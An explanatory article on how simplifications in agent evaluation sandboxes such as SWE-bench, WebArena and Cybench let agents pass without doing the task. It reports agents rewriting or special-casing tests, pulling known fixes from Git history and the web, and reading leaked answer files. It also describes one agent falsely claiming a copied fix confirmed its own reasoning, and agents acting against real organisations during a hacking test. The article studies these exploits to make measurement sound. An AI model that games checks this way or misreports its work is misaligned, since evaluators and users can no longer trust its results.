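# Which simplifications in agent evaluation sandboxes make exploits possible that deployment would not allow

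## What an agent evaluation sandbox is and what it leaves out

An agent evaluation sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which researchers test a language-model agent, which is a model that works in repeated steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a programming interface. The sandbox contains a copy of part of a real-world system, such as a code repository, a web shop or an airline's booking system. The agent works on a task until it stops or runs out of budget, and a grader, which is a program or sometimes another model, decides whether the run counts as a success. Developers publish the share of successful runs, called the pass rate, when they release a model, and buyers and government evaluators use it to estimate how well the agent would do the same work in deployment.

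The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the sandbox matches the real setting it copies. Every sandbox is easier, emptier or more static than that setting in some ways, and each of these differences is a simplification. Many simplifications only change how hard the task is. Others allow an exploit, which is a way to get a passing grade without doing what the task was meant to test. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking or cheating. An exploit is sandbox-only if it depends on a feature that real use does not have. When an agent passes by using one, the pass rate includes a success that could not happen in real use.

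### One task, from issue to verdict

The coding benchmark SWE-bench is a clear example of the parts of a sandbox. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the past work of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the code-hosting site GitHub and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing.

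This section uses SWE-bench to illustrate sandbox design because most later benchmarks of this kind copy its construction. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, for issues that include images and for longer tasks. SWE-bench itself is no longer a current measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in the successor that OpenAI had recommended.

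In one of the original tasks, scikit-learn-13328, a user of a machine-learning library reports that `HuberRegressor`, a tool for fitting a line to data, crashes with a type error when the input consists of true/false values. The user expects the library to convert these to numbers, as its ordinary linear regression does, and includes a few lines of code that reproduce the crash. The agent gets no description of the task other than this report.

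A laboratory runs the task with a harness, the software that starts the sandbox, passes messages and tool calls between the model and its tools, and collects the result. The harness starts a container, a self-contained file system with its own programs that behaves the same on any machine. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes ready-made containers for SWE-bench and describes them as having three layers. The bottom layer is the Ubuntu operating system with basic tools. The middle layer holds the Python version and the libraries that the project needed at the time. The top layer is the repository, which a script downloads and resets to its state just before the maintainers accepted the fix.

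The harness then prompts the model. In the set-up that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the prompt contains the issue, information about the repository and the available tools, a limit on how much text the model may process, and an instruction not to modify the tests. Next, the harness runs a loop in which the model names an action, the harness carries it out in the container, and the output goes back to the model. Many sources call this part of the harness the scaffold. On the scikit-learn task, an agent would probably run the user's example, see the crash, open `huber.py`, edit it and run the example again.

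*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists the reference answer and the hidden tests as what the benchmark holds back for grading. The reference answer is the fix that a human developer wrote, which for this task adds a type argument to an existing function call. One hidden test, `test_huber_bool`, fails before the fix and passes after it. Nine others pass both before and after, and they guard against a fix that breaks something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that the agent sees only the issue and the code, not the tests used for grading.

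When the agent stops, the harness extracts its edits as a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed. The grading procedure of Jimenez and colleagues resets the repository to the starting commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test files. It then looks up each of the ten tests by name in the log and counts any missing test as failed. The task fails if any of the ten tests fails, or if the patch cannot be applied even after an automatic repair. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still uses the same all-or-nothing rule.

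Jimenez and colleagues print one attempt at this task in full. Claude 2, a 2023 model, worked without tools. It received the relevant file in its prompt and wrote a patch in one go. The patch left the existing function call alone and added a helper that converts true/false values to numbers. It passed the tests, though Jimenez and colleagues found it less efficient than the reference answer and inconsistent with the style of the codebase. A maintainer might well have sent the patch back for these problems, but the grader could not detect them.

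### Web and tool-use sandboxes

A web sandbox gives the agent a website instead of the repository used in SWE-bench. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a shop's management system, filled with data sampled from real sites and packaged in containers that a laboratory can host itself. The agent reads pages, clicks, types and opens addresses. Its actions change the site directly rather than producing a patch that the harness could test elsewhere, and the grader checks either the agent's final answer or the state of the pages and databases. If the task is to find which customer has cancelled the most orders, the agent must return exactly the stored name. Where the wording of a correct answer can vary, a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the stored one. If the task is to ask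 on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, a script finds the newest post and checks that its address contains the name of the New York section and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

A tool-use sandbox also leaves out the website and keeps only the functions behind it. For the retail half of *$\tau$-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote 15 Python functions that read and change a small database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent also receives the shop's policy document and talks to a customer played by another language model, which follows a script the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The script is so specific that only one outcome fits both the customer's wishes and the policy. To pass, the agent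 must leave the database matching a stored copy of that outcome, in which the bottle is returned and nothing else changes, and its messages must contain the two amounts of money the customer asked about. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may not be sufficient for good service, since an agent that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and could still pass.

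### The common simplifications

The three designs differ in what they copy, but they leave out much the same things.

| Simplification | In the sandbox | Why builders accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshots | The repository, site or database stays at one date, and only the agent changes it. | Content on live sites shifts unpredictably, which, as Zhou and colleagues point out, obstructs fair comparison over time. |
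| Answers stored nearby | The task comes from finished work, so a solution already exists in the project's later history, online or in the benchmark's files. | Finished work supplies a reference answer cheaply and proves that the task has a solution. |
| Grading in the agent's own environment | The grader reads or runs things that the agent was able to change. | The result is there, as a database entry or an edited file. A separate clean copy costs time and storage. |
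| Mocked services | Short functions stand in for booking, payment and stock systems. | Yao and colleagues wanted the simplest workable design, to keep its parts consistent and the tasks easy to write. A mistake also charges nobody's card. |
| No delay | A refund or a cancellation takes effect at once. | Real waiting times would stretch a run from minutes to days. |
| No rate limits | The agent may call a tool or load a page as often as its budget allows. | Limits slow down parallel runs, and the CAPTCHAs with which live sites block bots would test the site's defences. |
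| Free resets | A script restores the starting state, whatever the agent did. | Repeated runs are comparable only if they start from the same place. |
| No other people | No colleague edits the same file and no forum member replies. At most a model plays one customer. | People are slow and expensive, and no two behave alike. |
| No reviewer | Nobody reads the work before it counts. | Tests and database comparisons are fast and spare the evaluator noisy human judgements. |

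Reproducibility, meaning that a test gives comparable results when repeated later or in another laboratory, explains much of the last column. It remains as pressing as it was for the early benchmarks. *WebAnything* (2026), a system that builds sandboxes automatically from real websites, is likewise motivated by the difficulty of setting the live web to a known state, repeating a test on it in the same way, and isolating it safely.

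Answers stored within the agent's reach are a partial exception, since nobody wants them there. They are usually a by-product of some other precaution. Jimenez and colleagues, for instance, worried that a project might later rewrite its history and destroy a task's starting point, so they made their own copy of each repository, including all its branches and version tags. They made these copies after the fixes had been written, so the copies contain the fixes too.

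Some simplifications put the agent at a disadvantage. An agent in SWE-bench cannot ask the author of an unclear issue to explain it, as a developer could. OpenAI describes another scikit-learn task whose hidden test checks for the exact wording of a warning message, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent never sees. A sandbox can be unfairly hard in one respect and open to exploits in another. Improving its realism need not improve its exploit resistance (how hard it is to pass without doing the task), or vice versa.

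### Cheating as a fault in the measurement

In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published a definition of cheating on evaluations that fits all three kinds of sandbox. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluators meant a task to measure and how they built it, solving the task in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish two kinds of cheating.

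In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. On the scikit-learn task, it might download a newer release of the library and copy the repaired lines. CAISI distinguishes this, which happens during the test, from training-data contamination, in which the model was trained on the benchmark's material. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get a high score without solving the task. The evaluator wants the bug fixed, but the grader only checks whether ten tests pass. Code that detects the data in `test_huber_bool` and handles it as a special case would pass, but other users would still encounter the crash.

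The definition applies whether or not the agent knew it was doing something wrong. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, states explicitly that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. Suppose an agent searches the repository's history to understand why a function looks the way it does, as a careful developer would, and finds the later fix. This isn't dishonest, but the pass is worthless as evidence that the agent can repair a bug nobody has repaired yet, just as it would be if the agent had looked for the answer on purpose. Such passes also distort comparisons between models, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions is at a disadvantage against one that does not. A pass rate does not measure whether a model knowingly breaks its instructions, though that matters a great deal for how far to trust it at work.

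Sorting exploits into CAISI's two kinds does not show which of them would work outside the sandbox. CAISI's description of solution contamination requires information beyond what the realistic setting would offer. Its description of grader gaming has no such condition, with good reason, since developers and their agents can write code that merely satisfies the tests in any real project too. When somebody reports a new bug in scikit-learn, no later release exists from which to copy the repair, so that shortcut is unavailable in deployment. The special case for the test data may still work there. If the project's own tests include that data and nobody reads the patch closely, the patch could be accepted in real work too, and the sandbox has then exposed a weakness that the real project shares. So the question for each entry in the table is whether it creates exploits that real use would not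 allow.

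## How to tell whether deployment would offer the same shortcut

Evaluators can ask three questions to tell whether deployment would allow an exploit. Which feature of the sandbox does the exploit use? Does the real setting have that feature? If so, would the exploit still be worthwhile there, where somebody may review the work, attempts may use up resources and mistakes may have consequences? An exploit is worthwhile if it gets the work accepted or achieves the agent's goal, without drawbacks that cancel the gain.

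The feature that an exploit depends on has to be described narrowly. "The agent used the package manager" is too broad, because developers install packages all the time. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had used a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and had then read the source code. That exploit depended on a public release that already contained the repair, and in deployment no such release would exist for any newly reported bug.

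A log of the run is usually enough to answer the first question. The other two require knowledge of a particular workplace, so their answers may differ between companies that use the same agent.

### Three classes of exploit

Some exploits have no counterpart in real use. The standard example is using a future commit, meaning the later fix left in a copied repository's history. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 search a repository's log for a string related to the tests and find a later commit that changed them, but it found no case of the model reading the fix itself. A pass that depends on a commit containing the fix should not count toward the score, and removing such commits does not make the sandbox less realistic. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, deletes everything in each repository's history after the starting commit but keeps the earlier history,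 which a developer could consult.

Other exploits work just as well in deployment. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from a written specification and a set of visible tests. When the task was to build a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the tests' inputs. A company that gave an agent the same specification and tests could have received the same table, along with a perfect test report. An evaluator shouldn't count this pass as a success, but it shows how the agent may behave in deployment, and redesigning the sandbox to prevent the exploit would remove that evidence.

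Some exploits would also be possible in deployment, but would have consequences there that the sandbox leaves out. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, called a flag. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried at least once to guess the flag from words in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts. None succeeded. Real login pages accept guesses too, but many lock the account after a few failures or alert an administrator. If guessing did work in such a sandbox, the sensible repair would be to add similar consequences, such as a limit on submissions. Banning guesses would make the sandbox less realistic, because real attackers guess too.

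An exploit's class can depend on what the score is meant to measure. On CVE-Bench, agents must use a known software vulnerability to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. GPT-4o did this once by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version succeeded through such attacks. Real attackers also flood servers, and defenders try to block them. If the score is meant to measure whether an agent can take a server offline, the run counts as a success, though the agent didn't have to get past those defenses. The run is no evidence that the agent can exploit the particular vulnerability.

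Whether the agent broke a rule is a separate question from whether deployment would offer the same shortcut. The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, by this definition, five models cheated on hacking tasks at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates don't show how many of the shortcuts would have worked against a real target.

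### Visible tests

Real repositories contain tests, and whoever works on the code can usually read, run and edit them. An exploit that uses visible tests is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the sandbox.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily agents use such exploits by giving them tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In the one-off variant, a single expected value changes, for example from 4 to 5. In the conflicting variant, the original check stays and a second one contradicts it. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered task that the original fix or an empty patch could still pass, which left 349 in each variant. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was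 wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one task from the web framework Django, where the tests required a single value to equal two different strings, it wrapped the value in a new class that counts as equal to any string. On another contradictory task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the function count its calls and give a different answer the second time. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly used the simpler method of editing the tests, despite the instruction not to.

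Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut the rate of violations to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the unaltered benchmark. Making them read-only restored the legitimate scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the test data or redefining equality. The three questions help a reader choose between these figures. A company that gives its agent the whole repository should look at the rate with full access, and one that locks its test files should look at the read-only rate. The near-zero rate with hidden tests is of little use to either company, because their agents can see the tests.

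Part of the 54% is probably due to the harness leaving out an option that developers normally have, which is to tell somebody that a test is wrong. In the main experiments, the harness reported each failed submission back to the agent and required it to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

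The 76% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where tests that flatly contradict the specification must be much rarer. On altered versions of short programming problems, GPT-5's one-off rate was 2.9%. *ImpossibleBench* also covers only Python and models from 2025 or earlier. It does show that the models will use the exploit under pressure, so the exploit can't be treated as an oddity of one benchmark.

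Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that no developer, tester or company he has worked with would bypass tests in this way, because the tests help them achieve their own goal of good software. This is a fair account of people who have to deal with the code afterwards, but it applies less well to an agent whose run ends when the tests pass. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents now write more code than any developer can review, so the test suite becomes the only check. If so, the exploit would work just as well in deployment.

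Their benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. In a database task, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test uses all three in one query. With every model, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an honest attempt whose parts don't work together leaves the same gap as a program that looks up the test answers. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if they were simply worse at writing large programs.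 The difference may not matter much to a buyer, since both kinds of program pass the tests and then fail in use.

### Tests that check the wrong thing

The tests in real repositories are also often poor graders. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. Because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, these percentages can't be applied directly to the other 362, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the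 benchmark.

One of the 82 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A working solution that uses a different name therefore fails before the tests start. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the description covers only one of them. Agents often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

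Flaws like these lower scores, but they also mean that a pass may require information that no honest reading of the task provides. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the Django issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 and inferred that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour. CAISI would class this as training-data contamination, but the three questions still apply. With a new request in deployment, there would be no later release for the model to recall, and a maintainer who cared about the parameter's name would have to tell the developer what it was.

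Tests that check too little, by contrast, also exist in the real project, because the benchmark takes its tests from the project's own pull requests. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, one of the four main faults was tests with such low coverage that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated part of the audit found it in 4.1%. OpenAI points out that people wrote those tests to validate one specific change, during long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A maintainer had usually read the change as well. The benchmark has no such review, so an incomplete fix that passes its weak tests would succeed in deployment only where nobody reads the change.

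### The missing reviewer

In a March 2026 study, the evaluation organisation METR restored the maintainer review that SWE-bench Verified leaves out. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The main analysis used patches that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

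Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed all its results as a share of that 68%. On this scale, maintainers would have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

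Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke different code or failed to fix the reported problem. METR found a similar drop when it counted any patch that a maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussiness about final details does not explain the result. It also checked 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid fix.

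The 24 points show roughly how much the score depends on leaving out the reviewer. They are not a count of exploits, since a clumsy but honest patch counts against the model just as a special case for the test data would. The measure is rough because the maintainers had no automatic checks to run and may have recognised old fixes, and because the agents had a single attempt with no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. METR thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Leaving out the reviewer lets bad patches through, but it also denies the agents advice that might have improved them.

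The answer to the third question depends on who reviews the work in deployment. A maintainer who reads the patch would probably notice a class that equals every string, but a team that merges whatever passes the tests would let it through. Many teams will use a second model as the reviewer, which helps only partly. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for violations in their altered SWE-bench tasks, the models caught 42 to 65% of them, compared with 86 to 89% on the shorter programming problems. In one case, the agent gave a deprecated setting priority and justified this as backward compatibility, and Claude Opus 4 accepted the justification and missed the violation.

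### The dispute over web search

Evaluators disagree about whether an agent that looks something up during a test is cheating. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* treats finding a fix through the network or the repository's history as exploitation that needs safeguards. An engineer working on a new bug would not find its fix by searching.

However, searching is part of the job. Chen and colleagues argue that many engineering tasks fail because the necessary information lies outside the repository, in another project or in documentation. Their benchmark includes such tasks, for example adapting a project to a new version of a library it depends on. When they prompted GPT-5.4 to use search, its average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7, with the largest gain on problems from scientific fields such as molecular dynamics. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also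 points out that real attackers are online, so a hacking test without internet access may not represent a realistic threat. A test with access can show how well a model uses known vulnerabilities, but not whether it would discover new ones.

Rules against searching can also be too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says its CVE-Bench instructions told agents to use only the files provided and not to look up additional details of the vulnerability. CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the source code of the software they were testing, as human researchers routinely do, so it rewrote the rule to allow source code but forbid published analyses and attack code. In its other logs, it found agents installing packages and consulting documentation, which it also regards as legitimate.

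Much of the dispute goes away if we first ask what the agent found, rather than whether it searched. An engineer with a new bug can consult documentation, earlier discussions and related projects, but not the merged fix for that bug. Chen and colleagues draw roughly this line, since their search set-up allows the open web but blocks the target repository and other pages that would reveal the solution. Jain takes a similar position in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis for the coding-tool company Cursor. Several models scored lower when Jain reran them with search and history restricted, yet he does not want every evaluation to cut off the internet. He considers access a problem when it changes what the score means.

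In deployment, the fix for a bug sometimes already exists elsewhere. A company that still runs an old version of a library may want exactly the repair that a newer release contains, and an agent that finds and adapts it has done good work. The same search is an exploit if the score is meant to measure whether an agent can write a fix on its own. Evaluators who report a pass rate from tasks with public fixes therefore need to say whether it is meant to measure that ability or the ability to find and adapt existing fixes.

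### Temptations that the sandbox removes

The three questions start from an exploit seen in the sandbox, so they cannot reveal misconduct that the sandbox never prompts. Finding such misconduct requires starting from the real job and asking what an agent could gain there by behaving badly. A coding sandbox has no sales targets, customer ratings or competing products, so an agent that never misbehaves in one may have had no reason to.

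Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built small simulations of such temptations. In one, the agent records sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails mention others it could log improperly, such as a colleague's. In another, the agent answers customer queries and is supposed to send each customer a link for rating its service, so it has a reason to leave out the link when a customer is angry. In a third, it sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing it with a better assistant. Across eight settings, three of them coding tasks, every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most settings, and the sales task was among those with the highest rates. These simulations are also simplified, so the rates may not carry over to a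 real sales team, but the temptations exist there too, and a test limited to repairing code would miss them.

Isolating a sandbox from the outside world also removes opportunities for misbehaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A sealed sandbox would have protected the project, but the agent would have had no outside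 project to attack, and the evaluators would have had no sign that it was willing to try.

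## Checking whether the agent can reach the answers

An agent with internet access can also look up the answers to its own test. This is easiest when the tasks are problems that somebody has already solved in public, as in SWE-bench. When a builder turns an old bug into a task, the fix is already in the project's repository, on the page where the maintainers discussed it, in every later release of the library and in other people's copies of the code. Once the builder publishes the benchmark, the fix is also in its data files and any copies of them. Resetting the repository to its state before the fix leaves all the other copies in place, and often leaves the fix in the repository as well.

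An auditor needs to know whether the agent could reach an answer and whether it used that answer to pass. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these questions with HackDetect, a procedure in which a language model reads the records of finished runs. If an agent opens an answer file but submits nothing from it, HackDetect does not count the score as misleading. A reachable answer is still reason enough to repair the sandbox, because the next model may use it.

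### Later commits and the SWE-bench leak

Most software projects record their history with Git, which stores each saved change as a commit. Resetting a repository to an earlier commit changes the visible files, but later commits can remain in a hidden folder named `.git`. The command `git log` lists only the commits that led up to the current state, while `git log --all` lists every commit that any branch or version tag leads to, including those made after the task's starting point. The agent can then print the fix with `git show` or apply it to the code with `git cherry-pick`.

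In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents were finding fixes this way on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers replied that their code to remove the later commits had not worked. They believed that only recent models had started to exploit this, and only in a small fraction of runs, though they had only quickly searched past logs. They released new containers without the later commits.

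A much larger effect emerged around the start of 2026. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, had reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which was surprisingly high for a model of 40 billion parameters. Readers of their published logs soon noticed the model looking up future commits. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, the developers had used outdated containers. They repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by a language model, cites a Berkeley group's finding that 24.4% of the original runs had copied the answer from the history. The developers' *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) says they trained the model on sequences of commits so that it would learn how projects change. This training may have made it more likely than other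 models to consult the history, but that is only a guess.

Old copies stayed in use even after that. Jain audited runs of Claude Opus 4.8 for Cursor later in 2026 and found that the agent had searched the history for the fix in 9% of them. SWE-bench's maintainers had by then removed the future history and done further clean-up, but Cursor had stored its images, the files from which a harness starts its containers, before the repair. Only laboratories that downloaded the images again got the repaired version. Anyone judging a SWE-bench score therefore needs to know which images were used, as well as when the test was run.

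### The web and newer packages

Removing the later commits achieves little if the agent can open the project's page on GitHub. In Cursor's audit, this was by far the more common route. Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web in 57% of runs and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In one run, on the database Druid, the agent queried GitHub's API for the files the original fix had changed, and the response also included the changes. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* reports 12 runs on the company's own benchmark in which agents looked for the original pull request, ten with Grok 4.5 and two with Composer 2.5.

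The agent can get the same code from a package registry, a public service from which developers install libraries. CAISI had left the internet on in its SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install whatever a task required. When it searched the logs, it found that o3 had solved 2 of 498 tasks by reading a newer version of the code. o3 once explained that it would download the original change from GitHub for "a lesson". CAISI found no case in which Opus 4, GPT-5, o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1-0528 succeeded this way.

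The hacking puzzles in Cybench come from past competitions, and contestants often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found that across 40 tasks, GPT-5 used such walkthroughs to solve puzzles three times and o3 did so once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for "HTB", the letters that began the flags in that competition. An agent attacking a server that nobody has broken into yet would have no walkthrough to find.

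CAISI's rates are low, but they include only successes that a person confirmed, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed others. They also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Cursor's 57% comes from a newer model on a different benchmark, and from an automatic audit that also counted failed runs. The figures suggest that lookups have become more common, but don't show by how much.

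### Published copies of the benchmark

Some answers are online only because the questions belong to a benchmark. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, hosts many benchmarks with their answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset that included the answers. In one log, an agent saw that the dataset's answer differed from its own and submitted the dataset's answer.

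Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by about half a point (0.034 × 15). That is small, although Han and colleagues note that one point can change the order of the leading models.

Asking the same questions again was necessary because affected and unaffected questions can differ in difficulty, which can hide the effect of a leak. On GPQA, a set of science questions, blocking Hugging Face lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the affected questions, even though agents had done no better on those questions than on the rest.

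Blocking one site leaves answers available on others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web, using a language model to judge whether a retrieved page contained the answer. They tested mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on medical questions. On the older benchmark MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In one case, it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and immediately dropped its own line of reasoning. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% overall, but they compared different groups of questions they assumed were equally hard, so this estimate is weaker than one from repeating the same questions.

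Some of these finds are possible only in a sandbox, while others could also happen in deployment. A user's new question won't have its answer in a benchmark dataset, so a pass that relies on Hugging Face is little evidence of how the agent would do in real use. But exam questions circulate on study sites whether or not a benchmark includes them, and a medical student who put one to a search agent would want it to find the page. A pass that relies on a study site is fair evidence that the agent can find information, but not that it can do medical reasoning, which most of these benchmarks are supposed to measure.

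### Files left inside the sandbox

An agent without a network connection may still find the answer on disk. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case from the security company Endor Labs' leaderboard for agents that repair vulnerable code. The prompt banned searching the web or the Git history for a fix. One task used Mako, a Python library for generating web pages. Its workspace still held a `.tox` folder, where a testing tool keeps installed copies of a project, and the copy of Mako there already contained the fix. Claude Opus 4.8 printed the fixed function from that copy and reproduced it character for character, including a comment with the original issue number.

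The agent then wrote that the installed copy confirmed what it had already worked out. Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the log that the copy could have confirmed. An auditor who read only the agent's closing explanation would have missed the exploit.

Leftovers of this kind accounted for only 6 of the 182 confirmed cases of cheating on that leaderboard, but they are hard to anticipate because any earlier step in building the sandbox can create them. Shao and colleagues found a SWE-bench Pro task, from the automation tool Ansible, where the agent could read both the fixed code and the hidden tests. Jain mentions an image that contained a newer copy of the program the agent was supposed to repair, from which the agent learned that somebody had already fixed the bug.

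Configuration files need the same attention, because builders often record what counts as success in the file that describes the task. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally included in the environment. WebArena's stored answers can leak through the browser, because browsers can open local files as well as websites. If a laboratory runs the agent's browser on the machine that holds the task files and doesn't block local addresses, the agent can read the expected answer without visiting the shopping site. The remedy is to keep these files on another machine, or at least under an account that the browser cannot use. Automatic auditors such as BenchJack, the subject of *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), can help find such flaws, but a builder can also open a terminal as the agent and search every readable file for the answer.

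### How much the leaks raised Cursor's scores

Cursor's study is the most useful of these for estimating the effect on scores, because it combines an audit of the agent's actions with a stricter rerun. For the audit, Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the full log, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs.

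Cursor then ran the tasks again in a stricter harness. Before the agent started, the harness deleted the `.git` folder and created a new repository with a single commit. It restored the original history only for grading, so that the tests would run as usual. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

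The losses on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, were smaller but followed a similar pattern.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Stricter harness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
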